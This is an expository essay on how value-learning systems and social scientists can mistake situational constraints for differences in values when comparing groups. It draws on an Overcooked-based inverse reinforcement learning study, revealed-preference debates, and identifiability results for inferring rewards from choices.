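# Telling Different Values from Different Circumstances When Comparing How Groups Behave

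## What a difference in behavior between groups could mean

Two groups of people in the same situation often behave differently. They may have different values, meaning they want or care about different things. Or they may care about the same things but differ in how much time they have, how practiced they are, or what they think the situation calls for. Economists, psychologists and anthropologists face this ambiguity whenever they compare groups. Some artificial intelligence researchers now face it too, because they are building *value learners*, systems that infer what people want or care about from what they do.

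In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI system could learn a culture's values by observing its members, roughly as a child does. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino, and had them make onion soup in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a timed cooking video game. They then trained one AI agent on each group's play. The agent that learned from Latino players was more inclined to help than the agent that learned from White players, and remained so when the researchers moved both agents to a problem about giving away money.

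### The kitchen experiment

The screen shows two chefs in side-by-side kitchens. To make a soup, a chef puts three onions in the pot, collects the cooked soup in a bowl and delivers it for 10 points. The onions are close to the stove in the left kitchen but a long walk away in the right one. The chef on the left can leave an onion for the chef on the right on a square between the kitchens called the cooperation bridge, but helping takes time the left chef could have spent on their own soup. A round lasts 60 seconds, and the screen always shows both scores and the remaining time.

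Participants first did a tutorial, where they had to show that they could move around, carry ingredients to the stove and deliver a soup before they could go on. They then played three rounds. In Rounds 1 and 3 they played in the easy kitchen. A computer program secretly controlled the other chef, and an exclamation mark, the signal for help, appeared every time that chef passed the bridge empty-handed. In Round 2 they played in the hard kitchen, where the program now left onions on the bridge for a random half of the participants and never did for the other half.

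The researchers paid people for taking part but not for soups. The two-thirds of participants recruited through the platform Prolific received $2.00 for about ten minutes. A player who gave away an onion therefore lost points but no money.

The measure of altruism was the number of onions shared per soup delivered. In Round 1, Latino participants averaged 0.24 and White participants 0.14, with standard deviations (how widely individuals vary around their group's average) of 0.28 and 0.21. If the two groups behaved alike, a gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. The gap of 0.10 is still modest compared with the variation within each group. It is about four tenths of a standard deviation, so many White participants shared more than the average Latino participant, and many Latino participants shared less than the average White participant.

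The difference between the groups was statistically significant only in Round 1. By Round 3, the participants' own experience had also affected how much they shared. Those who had received onions in Round 2 shared significantly more than they had at the start, while those who had received none shared about as much as before. In a supplement, Oliveira and colleagues report that men shared more than women in Round 1, and that the Latino group still shared significantly more than the White group after controlling for age, gender and political orientation.

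The researchers had predicted the Round 1 gap. They cite earlier work that describes Latinos in the United States as more collectivist than Whites, meaning that they give more weight to group harmony and other people's welfare. Two of the researchers, Cortes Barragan and Meltzoff (2026), later found that Latino children aged four to seven were more likely to be generous if their caregivers held strongly to *simpatía*, a cultural value of kindness toward others. A comparison within one group can't explain a gap between two, but it does make values a reasonable first guess.

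### From behavior to a reward function

The players' "values" were inferred from their moves using inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, a rule that scores each outcome or situation by how much it is wanted, and the system tries things out until it finds behavior that earns a high total. The rule is easy to write for chess, where a win can score 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, but nobody knows how to write one for cleaning a table or being a good neighbor. IRL starts from behavior and looks for the reward function that the behavior appears to pursue. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, introduced the problem in 2000. The University of Washington's account of the cooking-game study illustrates the difference with tennis: a robot trained in the ordinary way gets a reward when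 it scores a point, while a robot trained with IRL watches professionals and infers that scoring points is the goal.

A system could copy what people do without a theory of why they do it, and this works well while the situation stays the same. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a system that infers the reward function behind people's choices can also work out what to do in situations that nobody demonstrated. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved overall route quality by 16 to 24 percent. But they explain that this inference requires assuming that people choose so as to get the most of what they want, given what they believe. *Machine Theory of Mind and the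 Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes the assumption in much the same way, saying that the person acts effectively to achieve what they want.

Even with that assumption, many reward functions fit the same behavior, including one that gives every situation a zero. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by treating behavior as a matter of probability. If $R(\zeta)$ is the total reward collected along a path $\zeta$, then the probability that a person takes that path is

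$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{R(\zeta)}}{\sum_{\zeta'} e^{R(\zeta')}}$$

where the sum runs over all the paths the person could have taken. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's odds by about 2.7. The algorithm begins with a guess at the reward, computes how often someone with that reward would end up in each kind of situation, and compares the result with what people did. Where people went more often than predicted, the reward goes up, and where they went less often it comes down, until prediction and observation match.

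The formula attributes the whole difference in behavior between two players to reward, because reward is the only thing in it that can vary from one player to the other. Suppose a player with an onion can only share it via the bridge or cook it in their own pot. One player shares one time in four, and another one time in ten. The formula then puts the reward for sharing 1.1 units below the reward for cooking for the first player, and 2.2 units below for the second.

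Oliveira and colleagues used a later version of the method. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) had replaced the original's weighted sum of features with a neural network, which can represent more complex reward functions. Oliveira's team used only data from Round 1. They cut each player's round into short stretches, from picking up an onion to putting it down on the bridge or in the pot, and dropped the moments when the player was standing still. Of the remaining 2,958 stretches, 476 (16 percent) ended at the bridge. The team described each moment with eighteen numbers, including where the chef stood relative to the onions, the bridge and the stove, which way the chef was facing, and whether the other chef had an onion. They then trained four reward functions, one for each group of participants and two for artificial extremes, an agent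 that shares every onion and an agent that shares none.

The most important number here is the reward for the other player having an onion. It was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group, on a scale from 0 for an agent that never shares to 1 for an agent that always shares. Everyone had a reward of 1 for onions in their own pot.

### Carrying the numbers to a new problem

The researchers then tested whether these rewards would transfer. They first rearranged the kitchen in six ways, some making helping quicker than cooking and others making it slower. The agent that had learned from Latino players scored higher on their measure of preference for helping in all six layouts, with no further training.

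The second test replaced the kitchen with a decision about donating money. An agent starts with 5 units of money and a poorer neighbor with 2. At every step, each loses 1 unit, or sometimes 2, to expenses. Occasional paydays bring the agent 5, 10 or 15 units and the neighbor only 2. At each step, the agent either keeps its money or donates 1 unit, and it receives a penalty whenever its balance falls to zero. The researchers translated the rewards by hand, so that "the other player has an onion" became "the other agent has the resource", and kept the values at 0.27 and 0.08. Over a hundred episodes of a hundred steps each, the agent with the Latino rewards donated more often than the agent with the White rewards. Both agents tended to give when they had plenty of money and the neighbor had none. The agent with the Latino rewards still donated more often when the researchers doubled the length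 of the episodes and when they changed how often the larger expense came up.

Oliveira and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, and they describe what the agents learned as a limited type of altruistic behavior in an online game. They want to see the approach tried with more cultural groups, in richer tasks and in the real world. Rajesh Rao, the senior author, told the University of Washington that a company could potentially use such an approach to fine-tune a model to a culture's values before deploying it in that culture.

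The claim has two parts, and the first could be true without the second. The first is that an agent can reproduce a group's average level of sharing, which would be true whatever caused the gap between the groups. The second is that the agent has learned something about what the group values and can apply it in new situations. The researchers stress the second part, since an ordinary copying method could have achieved the first. But the second part is true only if the gap comes, at least in good part, from a difference in values.

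The same dependence appears elsewhere in the field. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) go beyond a single reward number with a method that learns what each of several named values means in a given setting, and then how much weight each agent gives each value. They tested it in two simulations, one of firefighting and one of route choice in a road network modeled on Shanghai's. But they designed it for agents whose behavior is primarily guided by values, and we would like to find out whether that is true of people.

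### Other reasons for a gap

A *situational constraint* is anything other than values that shapes behavior. The list below covers the constraints most likely to matter when one group helps more than another. The last item instead concerns who ended up in the comparison.

- Attention. A driver working out an unfamiliar junction doesn't see the neighbor waving from the sidewalk. The neighbor may well put it down to coldness.
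- Time pressure. A commuter with one minute to catch a train walks past a dropped glove that the same commuter would pick up on a Sunday. Hurry can also change how people think a task through: Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, cite evidence that people under time pressure may plan fewer steps ahead.
- Skill. A confident cook has friends over every month. Someone just as fond of the same friends, but afraid of burning the rice, suggests a café. Skill also changes while one watches, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) takes up the case of a person who is still learning the task, where earlier methods had treated the person's way of acting as fixed.
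- Norms about strangers. A *social norm* is a shared expectation about what people do, or ought to do, in a kind of situation. In one town, an offer to carry a stranger's suitcase up the station stairs earns thanks. In another it looks like the start of a theft, and kind people there keep their hands to themselves.
- Task construal, which is what a person takes the situation to be, including its rules, its purpose and who is watching. At a pub quiz, one team thinks it is in a contest and guards its answers. The next table thinks it is having a night out and shouts them across the room.
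- Resources. One coworker lends out her car for the weekend because her household has two. Another says no because he has one, and needs it for a Saturday shift.
- Sample composition. A library counts the loans at two branches one Tuesday morning and concludes that the first neighborhood has a taste for crime novels. The minibus from the retirement home had stopped at that branch at ten.

One difference in circumstances can lead to others. Someone new to a game feels more time pressure than an experienced player and has less attention left for other players, so a single difference in experience can look like three differences in character. Circumstances can also hide a difference in values, so similar behavior needs as much explanation as different behavior. If the more generous of two groups is also more hurried, the two may help equally often, and an observer who looks only at the totals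 will conclude that they care equally.

A few items on the list of constraints are arguable. Someone who follows a norm about strangers may also believe in it, and then the norm may not belong on the list. Other cases are clear enough, and one of them is enough to show why the distinction between values and constraints matters.

### Why it matters which explanation is right

Suppose two groups play a round in the kitchen and the first group shares more. One possible explanation is that its members care more about how the other chef is doing. Suppose every player then gets ten dollars and a free afternoon, with no clock or keyboard, and is asked whether they would like to give some of the money to a stranger. If the first group shared more in the kitchen because it cared more, it should, other things equal, give more here too.

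In a second version, both groups care equally, but players in the first group are faster. They can drop an onion on the bridge and still finish their own soup, while players in the second group struggle to finish a soup at all. Speed doesn't help when making a donation without a deadline, so the two groups should give about the same.

A value learner that attributes the entire kitchen gap to differences in reward will predict unequal donations in both versions, and it will be wrong in the second. More rounds of the same game would not correct the error, because the kitchen data could look identical in the two versions. Kim and colleagues note that several pairs of reward and planning process can generate the same behavior.

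Economists, like IRL researchers, estimate preferences to predict behavior after circumstances change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Danish taxes on new cars, which are among the highest in the world and have varied so little that past behavior is a poor guide to what a tax cut would do. A team of economists therefore estimated what Danish car owners want under the existing tax and used the estimates to compute what they would do under other taxes. This calculation assumes that changing the tax doesn't change what people want. It also depends on not mistaking circumstances for wants. Suppose people in some towns kept old cars because the nearest dealer was two hours away, but the economists concluded that they preferred old cars. The forecast would go wrong as soon as a dealer opened nearby.

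A value learner that mistakes circumstances for values harms the people it misreads. Suppose a budgeting assistant were tuned to a culture before deployment, as Rao suggests, using training data from the second version of the story. It might suggest that members of the slower group give less to charity, on the assumption that people like them want to, when the only observation was that they were slow at a game. Mistaking values for circumstances also does harm. If a family keeps Saturdays free of work for religious reasons, an assistant that blamed the empty Saturdays on bad scheduling would keep trying to fill them.

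Speed is a convenient example because it should not affect the donation at all. Other constraints would still affect some donations. A norm against approaching strangers might well reduce donations to a stranger but not to a cousin. If one group shared less because it took the game for a contest, the gap should close in a donation that nobody could mistake for a contest, and might reopen if the organizers put up a leaderboard. Each explanation therefore leads to different predictions about where a gap will persist, which an investigator can test.

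The order of the tests matters because the later ones depend on the earlier. An investigator first has to decide what counts as a value, in order to tell which of the differences above are constraints, and has to understand why observing more choices cannot settle the matter. The next step is to find out what each group took the situation to be, because two groups that thought they were playing different games did not face the same choice. If they did face the same choice, the investigator still has to check that the act being compared, such as leaving an onion on a bridge, measures the same value in both groups. It then makes sense to estimate how much of a gap comes from attention and time pressure, and how much from skill and effort. After that, the investigator can change the situation on purpose and see whether the difference remains. The cooking-game study has published data and code,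 so it is a good place to apply all of these checks together and to work out what a system may safely learn from a gap like the one between 0.24 and 0.14.

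## Deciding what will count as a value

A dinner guest would like an apple but leaves the last one for the others. She may value consideration for others, or manners may have kept her from taking what she wanted. An investigator comparing her family with another has to decide which of these to record before counting how many apples each family takes. Economists and philosophers have argued for most of a century about how to decide, and one school of economists tried to avoid the decision.

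### Preference as a pattern in choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to rid economics of utility, the inner satisfaction that economists used to explain what people buy but did not know how to measure. He wanted to work from observable choices alone. A *revealed preference* is one that an observer attributes to a person because it fits the person's choices. The main requirement is that those choices be consistent. For example, a customer who picks tea when coffee is also on offer must not pick coffee from another menu that includes tea. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes what followed. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added further conditions and showed that anyone whose choices meet them behaves like someone maximizing a utility function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of choices. Economists now fit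 a utility function to observed choices and use it to predict choices from new menus.

On the strictest version of this view, a preference is just a pattern of behavior. If one group leaves more onions on the bridge, its members prefer leaving onions, and it makes no sense to ask whether they value helping or merely had time to help.

The economist Amartya Sen used the last piece of fruit to show what is wrong with Samuelson's requirement. A guest who would take an apple from a bowl of two takes nothing when there is only one. Her choices violate the requirement, but she isn't confused, because taking an apple means something different when it is the last. Two families with the same taste for apples and the same manners will therefore eat different numbers of them if one family keeps fewer apples in its bowl.

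Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment in "Rational Fools" (1977). A person acts from sympathy when she helps a stranger because the stranger's distress upsets her, and she feels better for having helped. But people also help because they think it is right, expecting to feel no better, or even worse, afterward. Sen calls this commitment, and when people act from it, their choices are a poor guide to what would make them better off.

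The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices reveal preferences only when we also know what the chooser believes. In an example that Beck repeats, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she mistakes it for avocado. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will wrongly expect her to choose it again.

The same problem arises in fieldwork. In *Preferences and constraints*, Pisor, Gervais and colleagues (2020) describe a game in Bolivia in which Tsimane' people, an indigenous group, divided coins among strangers whose photographs, names and ethnic groups they were shown. The players were 60 percent less likely to give a coin to someone from a group they saw as having good access to markets, and they gave more to other Tsimane'. In interviews afterwards, they often said they wanted the money to go to people in greater need, and the Tsimane' commonly believe they have less than other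 groups in Bolivia. Given that belief, a preference for helping the poor would lead players to divide the coins in the same way as a preference for their own people.

### The case for staying with choices

Economists who study only choices have good reasons to do so, and the philosopher Johanna Thoma has given the strongest. People act from habit, impulse, obligation and calculation, and psychologists disagree about how these motives work. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that a theory of consistent choice can leave the motives unspecified. The theory then covers anyone who responds consistently to what they notice about their options, and researchers have applied it fruitfully even to rats and pigeons.

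She also doubts that the preferences in economists' models are states of mind. Suppose a woman drinks coffee on Monday because she likes the taste, and tea on Tuesday to calm her nerves before an important meeting. To describe her choices as consistent, a model needs options as detailed as "coffee on a day without an important meeting". But the woman just likes coffee, and people seldom form attitudes toward options that specific.

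Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) concedes that economists must take beliefs into account when they describe the options. The description has to fit what the chooser believes and include any feature that would change the choice if the chooser thought it was there. On this approach, Sam chose what she believed was avocado, and the dinner guest declined "the last apple", which is a different option from "one of two apples". Neither choice is then a counterexample.

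Beck replies that an economist cannot know which features to include without finding out what motivates the chooser. Someone who has watched the coffee drinker only on quiet days will conclude that she prefers coffee to tea. That fits every observation so far but will wrongly predict her choice on the morning of her next meeting. The philosopher Francesco Guala takes a position in between. He holds that a preference is a disposition to choose that depends on the person's beliefs, and that many different inner workings could produce it.

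I think a value learner runs into trouble with Thoma's defense at a different point.

An investigator can always make a player's choices in the cooking game consistent by including every circumstance in the description of each option. The player then has a preference about, for example, leaving an onion on the bridge with forty seconds left and an unfamiliar keyboard. That preference may predict the player's next round very well, but it is little help in predicting a donation. Thoma accepts that explaining behavior takes broader attitudes, such as a liking for coffee, and that investigators have to infer these from the pattern of detailed preferences. Anyone who uses a number from the cooking game to predict choices about money is making such an inference, and has to say which details of the game to ignore.

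### Liking one pen and taking another

The inference also assumes that people choose what they like, and do so to the same extent everywhere. Savani, Markus and Conner, in *Let Your Preference Be Your Guide?* (2008), tested this with students in Mumbai and northern California by measuring liking and choosing separately instead of inferring one from the other.

In one study, 30 North American and 30 Indian students rated pictures of 64 everyday consumer items on a scale from 1 to 4. They then saw the items again in sixteen groups of four and said which one they would pick for themselves. The North Americans picked the item they had rated highest 73 percent of the time, and the Indians 63 percent. In the next study, students answered six questions about each of five black gel pens and then chose one to keep. Of the 49 North Americans, 84 percent took the pen they had rated highest, compared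 with 62 percent of the 60 Indians.

The ratings do not seem to have been less accurate in Mumbai, since the six questions agreed with one another equally well in both groups, and the Indian students' ratings differed more from pen to pen. Nor do the Indian students seem to have avoided the most valuable pen because they thought it too much for ten minutes' work. In a follow-up with 102 more students in India, a pen's perceived price did not help predict which one they took, and 67 percent took their favorite. The Indian students also had no trouble knowing what they liked. In separate studies they rated items about as fast as the North Americans did, but took longer to choose, 4.3 seconds against 3.8.

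Savani and her colleagues' explanation would be easy to overstate.

 

Savani and colleagues infer that the two groups have learned different ideas of how to act well. On their account, a good choice in middle-class North America expresses one's own preferences, while in middle-class India it also takes account of other people's expectations and may call for restraint. The pen choices do not establish this, and there is a simpler possible explanation. In related work, two of the researchers found that Indian students' choices followed the practicality of an item more closely than North American students' choices did. The researchers also limit their conclusions to everyday purchases by educated, urban, middle-class young people.

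Whatever the explanation, the result is a warning for any system that works backward from choices. Take the maximum entropy formula from the cooking-game study and apply it to the pens, treating the four pens that a student liked less as equal. If the favorite is worth $d$ units more than each of the others, the chance of taking it is

$$\frac{e^{d}}{e^{d}+4}$$

$d$ has to be 3.0 to get 84 percent and 1.9 to get 62 percent. A value learner would infer that the Indian students cared less about which pen they got, but their own ratings suggest that, if anything, they cared more.

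### Private-world and real-world preferences

Pisor and colleagues, who are anthropologists, distinguish *private-world preferences*, which are what people would do under minimal constraints, from *real-world preferences*, which are what they prefer to do given the constraints they live under. A mother with three hungry children may wish to feed her neighbor but never do it. She has both a private-world preference to share her food and a real-world preference to keep it.

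Researchers can design a game to measure either private-world or real-world preferences. To measure private-world preferences, they hand out the coins and let people decide in private, so that nobody has to give their own money or risk their reputation. In a Colombian fishing community, people short of food gave as readily as their neighbors once they had coins to give. To measure real-world preferences, researchers put the relevant parts of daily life back in, by naming the recipients or having people earn the money first.

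Which kind of preference a value learner should aim for depends on how the learned reward will be used. A planner who wants to know whether villagers will respect a new no-fishing zone needs their real-world preferences, because the villagers will still have families to feed when the zone opens. A system that applies a reward under different constraints, such as one learned in the kitchen and applied to the donation problem, needs private-world preferences and a new account of the constraints. An assistant that acts on someone's behalf needs both kinds of preference. It should not give away the mother's food while her children are hungry, but if she finds a better job, it should take into account that she had wanted to feed the neighbor.

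### Norms that people have made their own

Norms are hard to classify because they can act as either preferences or constraints. Pisor and colleagues list values that people have learned from others and internalized, such as ideas of what makes someone good or bad, among the sources of preferences. They list obligations and sanctions, such as having to share money when asked, among the constraints. But some people can follow a rule because they believe in it while others follow the same rule because they fear the consequences of breaking it.

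Suppose a group has a rule that hosts feed visitors before themselves. An investigator who counts the rule as a constraint will try to remove its effect, to find out how generous these people are apart from it. An assistant built on the result might suggest eating before the visitor arrives, which would be wrong for a host who believes in the rule. If the investigator counts the rule as a value, the assistant will help the host shop for the visitor's meal, which would be wrong for a host who follows the rule only because she fears her mother-in-law.

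Treating all duties as constraints would also misread some groups more than others. In a 1995 survey that Savani and colleagues cite, about half of the Indian respondents, but only 5 percent of the North Americans, would marry someone they did not love who met all their requirements. If their families' wishes are part of the reason, those wishes may stand in the way of what the respondents want from a marriage, or may be part of what they want. Savani and colleagues quote the psychologist Joan Miller, who describes a sense of "freely acting to meet the perceived requirements of duty". In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) likewise counts both desires and commitments as part of a person's own interests.

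It is reasonable to count a norm as one of a person's values if she would keep to it when nobody was watching and would stand by it on reflection. If she would do neither, the norm is a constraint.

Pisor and colleagues describe a game that can show whether people follow a rule when unobserved. A player sits alone with thirty coins, two cups and a die that has three sides of one color and three of another. For each coin, the player silently picks a cup and a color, then rolls. If that color comes up, the player is supposed to put the coin in the chosen cup, and otherwise in the other one. One cup may be for the player and the other for a distant stranger of the same religion. Nobody can catch a player cheating, but honest players will average fifteen coins in each cup. One honest player will often be two or three coins off, while the average of a hundred honest players will usually be within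 half a coin of fifteen.

A test of whether people still act on a value without onlookers has to keep the person who benefits present. People do not stand up for a grandmother who is not in the room, but their respect for her can still be sincere. Some audiences cannot be removed. Researchers have used a die-rolling game to study belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, and a player who believes in such a god always believes they are being watched.

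What people endorse on reflection can therefore differ from what they do in private. A man who learned as a boy to clear his plate still does so when he eats alone, but wishes he could stop. For most purposes, his rule counts as a constraint. A woman who believes in declaring all her income leaves some out when she is sure that nobody will check. A forecast of tax receipts should be based on what she does, but someone helping her with her accounts should also know what she believes.

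There is evidence on whether onlookers influenced the students in Mumbai, but not on whether the students would defend their choices on reflection. In five further studies, the researchers varied how much the choice involved other people, and in one of them a friend watched the student choose. The link between ratings and choices stayed about the same, so the students probably did not pass over their favorite pens to impress a friend.

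### Whether anyone has the preferences that remain

One objection to asking what people would endorse on reflection is that they may have no underlying preference to discover. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) raise this objection against economists who try to work out what people would choose with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. They argue that such economists in effect picture a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in the agent. In their example, Joe takes cake when the cafeteria displays the cake more prominently and fruit when it displays the fruit more prominently. Even if Joe had unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control, and so knew exactly what the cake would do for his pleasure and what the fruit would do for his health,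 there might be no correct way to weigh one against the other. In that case he makes no mistake by taking whichever catches his eye, and an investigator who removes the influence of the display may find no preference left.

Hausman replied that one can sometimes tell what Joe prefers without imagining an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, health matters more to him than sweets. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that regret depends on the situation too. Joe regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria, without enough money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking Joe which regret reflects his true self does not help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when asked.

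Thoma's 2026 paper shows that part of the idea can be kept. Joe's corrected preferences need not already exist inside him. They can be the ones he ought to have, given everything he wants and is committed to. But if his wants are vague, or he has never settled how to weigh them, several rankings may fit them equally well. Until he settles on one, there is no fact about which is his, and an investigator should leave the answer open. For norms, this means asking people in more than one setting whether they stand by a norm, and counting it as endorsed only if the answer stays the same.

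Comparing groups does not require preferences free of all context. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that some choices are plain mistakes, as when complicated tariffs lead people to pay more than they need to for the same energy. A player who drops an onion on the bridge by pressing the wrong key has made the same kind of mistake. Pisor and colleagues advise researchers to be deliberate about which constraints they relax. To find out whether time pressure explains a gap, researchers have to remove it for both groups, but they can leave the rest of the groups' circumstances as they are.

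### Putting the decision in writing

Investigators should write down which differences will count as differences in values before they look at the data, because they can't determine this from the data alone. Once they have seen a gap, they can too easily choose labels that fit what they hoped to find. If one group shared more, for example, they might call it generous and say the other was only following a custom, or the other way round.

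The note can be short. It should state what the learned reward is for, describe the options as the participants understood them, and sort the possible sources of a gap into values and constraints. Where the sorting depends on a fact about the participants, it should name the observation that would settle it. For a game like the one with the onions, it might read:

> We want to predict donations by people who are not in a hurry. We will count caring about how the other player does as a value. We will also count a rule about helping anyone who asks as a value, if players follow it when they believe nobody can see their choices and still defend it a week later. If they follow the rule only when observed and do not defend it, we will count it as a constraint, along with speed, practice and failing to notice the request. If players follow a rule in private but disown it, or defend it but break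 it, we will report the comparison twice, counting the rule first as a value and then as a constraint.

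## Why choices alone cannot separate values from everything else

An investigator who watches two groups play can learn exactly how often each group shares, but she cannot learn why from watching alone, however long she watches. Researchers have proved this, starting from a rule for how values turn into choices.

### From values to choices

If a player with an onion shares it 73 percent of the time, the odds of sharing are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the odds, which is zero when both options are equally likely, positive when the player favors sharing and negative when the player favors keeping. In the maximum entropy formula from the cooking-game study, the log odds are simply the difference in reward between the two options. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, uses a rule with two more ingredients:

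$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\eta+\beta\,\Delta$$

Here $p$ is the probability of choosing an option, and $\Delta$ is how much more the person would value it than the alternative after thinking through everything relevant. The *attention multiplier*, $\beta$, is how strongly $\Delta$ affects the choice. It is low when people are hurried, distracted or careless. The *default*, $\eta$, is a tendency to choose one option regardless of how much the person values it, such as a habit of taking whichever leaflet is on the left.

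The rule comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the effort of looking closely against the benefit of choosing well. In that theory $\beta$ is one divided by the effort required to get information, so it halves when finding out which option is better takes twice as much effort. The theory yields exactly this rule only under special conditions, and Xing otherwise treats the rule as an approximation.

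Consider two groups that both value sharing over keeping by 1 unit, with no default either way. The first group has a $\beta$ of 0.5, perhaps because its members are still getting used to the keyboard, and the second has a $\beta$ of 1. Their log odds of sharing are 0.5 and 1, so the first group shares 62 percent of the time and the second 73 percent. A value learner that sets $\beta$ to 1 for everyone will estimate value differences of 0.5 and 1, so the second group's preference for sharing will look twice as strong as the first's even though the two are equal.

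Other explanations fit the same percentages. In each row of this table, the second group is unchanged and the first group has a combination that produces 62 percent.

| What sets the first group apart | $\Delta$ | $\beta$ | $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower attention | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Caring less | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| A default against sharing | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Caring more, with lower attention and a default against sharing | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

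In the last row, the group that shares less is the one that cares more.

Choices that split nearly evenly are especially easy to misread. Xing points out that a comparison can be hard either because the options are close in value or because a large difference between them is hidden. Parents may divide evenly between two child car seats because the seats are equally good, or because only one protects a child in a side impact and this isn't printed on the box.

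### Any behavior fits any reward

Observing more kinds of choices would not remove the ambiguity. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) imagines an observer who knows a person's entire policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. It treats the policy as the result of a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into action, including the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer's task is to work back from the policy to the planner and the reward.

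Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that produces the same policy whatever reward function it receives. An observer who knows everything about a person's behavior therefore still cannot rule out any reward function.

Some of the pairs that fit are absurd. For example, three such pairs perfectly predict the behavior of a player who shares an onion whenever the other chef asks. The first gives her no wants and a planner that shares by fixed routine. The second gives her a reward of 1 for exactly what she does in each situation, and a planner that picks whatever has the highest immediate reward. The third reverses the signs of the second pair's reward and planner, so that she hates everything she does and always picks what she hates most.

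Scientists normally prefer the simplest sensible explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not rule out the absurd pairs if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. A program for any pair that fits the person's behavior can generate that behavior by running the planner on the reward. A few more lines turn the behavior into an absurd pair. So the program for an absurd pair need never be much longer than the shortest program for a pair that fits, at least in any ordinary programming language.

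A faithful account of a person is probably much longer, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A faithful planner would have to reproduce both effects. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the faithful account is longer but do not prove it. They do prove that reversing the sign of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to the length. Simplicity is therefore not enough to distinguish someone who wants to help from someone who wants to hinder but always helps by mistake.

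Opposite desires can also lead to the same act without either explanation being absurd. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that loses only if he has exactly two particular cards. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. Her call is consistent with two rewards that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he has the two cards.

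The theorem implies that, for any reward function and any two groups, there is a planner for each group that turns that reward function into the group's behavior. Even a large difference in behavior therefore doesn't prove that the groups have different values. It also doesn't prove that their planners differ, because a planner that always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward can produce any behavior, given the right reward function.

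If an investigator assumes that both groups have the same planner, any difference in their behavior must come from a difference in reward. She still cannot tell which group cares more about helping, because reversing the signs of the planner and both rewards leaves every choice the same but switches which group cares more. To tell, she must also assume something about what the shared planner is like.

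### Sensible explanations compete too

A player who always does what she hates is implausible, and the mild assumption that people tend to choose what they value would rule her out. Xing's rule already includes this assumption, since $\beta$ can be zero but never negative, but much of the ambiguity remains.

Xing proves that if defaults can take any value, every set of values fits every set of choice percentages. Given log odds of 1, for example, a person may value the chosen option 3 units *less* than the alternative and have a default of 4 in its favor. If there are no defaults, the option people choose more often must be the one they value more. But the choices don't show how much more they value it, because log odds of 1 could come from a value difference of 10 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, or a value difference of 0.1 and a $\beta$ of 10. An investigator who can rule out defaults may therefore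 learn that both groups prefer sharing, but not which group prefers it more.

More choices do not help, and the reason lies in what a single choice can measure. Statisticians use *Fisher information* to describe how much an observation helps to pin down an unknown quantity. When the default is known but $\Delta$ and $\beta$ are not, the information in one choice is

$$p(1-p)\begin{pmatrix}\beta^2 & \beta\Delta\\ \beta\Delta & \Delta^2\end{pmatrix}$$

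This matrix has rank one, so the choice gives information only about the product $\beta\Delta$. If $\Delta$ doubles and $\beta$ halves, the probability of every choice stays the same. Repeating the choice a thousand times multiplies the matrix by a thousand, but its rank is still one. The repetitions therefore make the estimate of the product more precise without separating $\beta$ from $\Delta$.

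If the investigator does know $\beta$, low attention only increases the number of choices the study needs. The information about $\Delta$ shrinks with the square of $\beta$, so halving attention requires about four times as many choices. By Xing's bound, determining whether $\Delta$ is 1 or −1 with at most a 5 percent chance of error takes at least 324 choices when $\beta$ is 0.1, and at least 1,296 when it is 0.05.

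When one group's attention is lower by the same factor in every comparison, all its fitted values shrink but keep their order. Attention that varies from one comparison to the next can distort these values more, as Xing shows with a three-item example.

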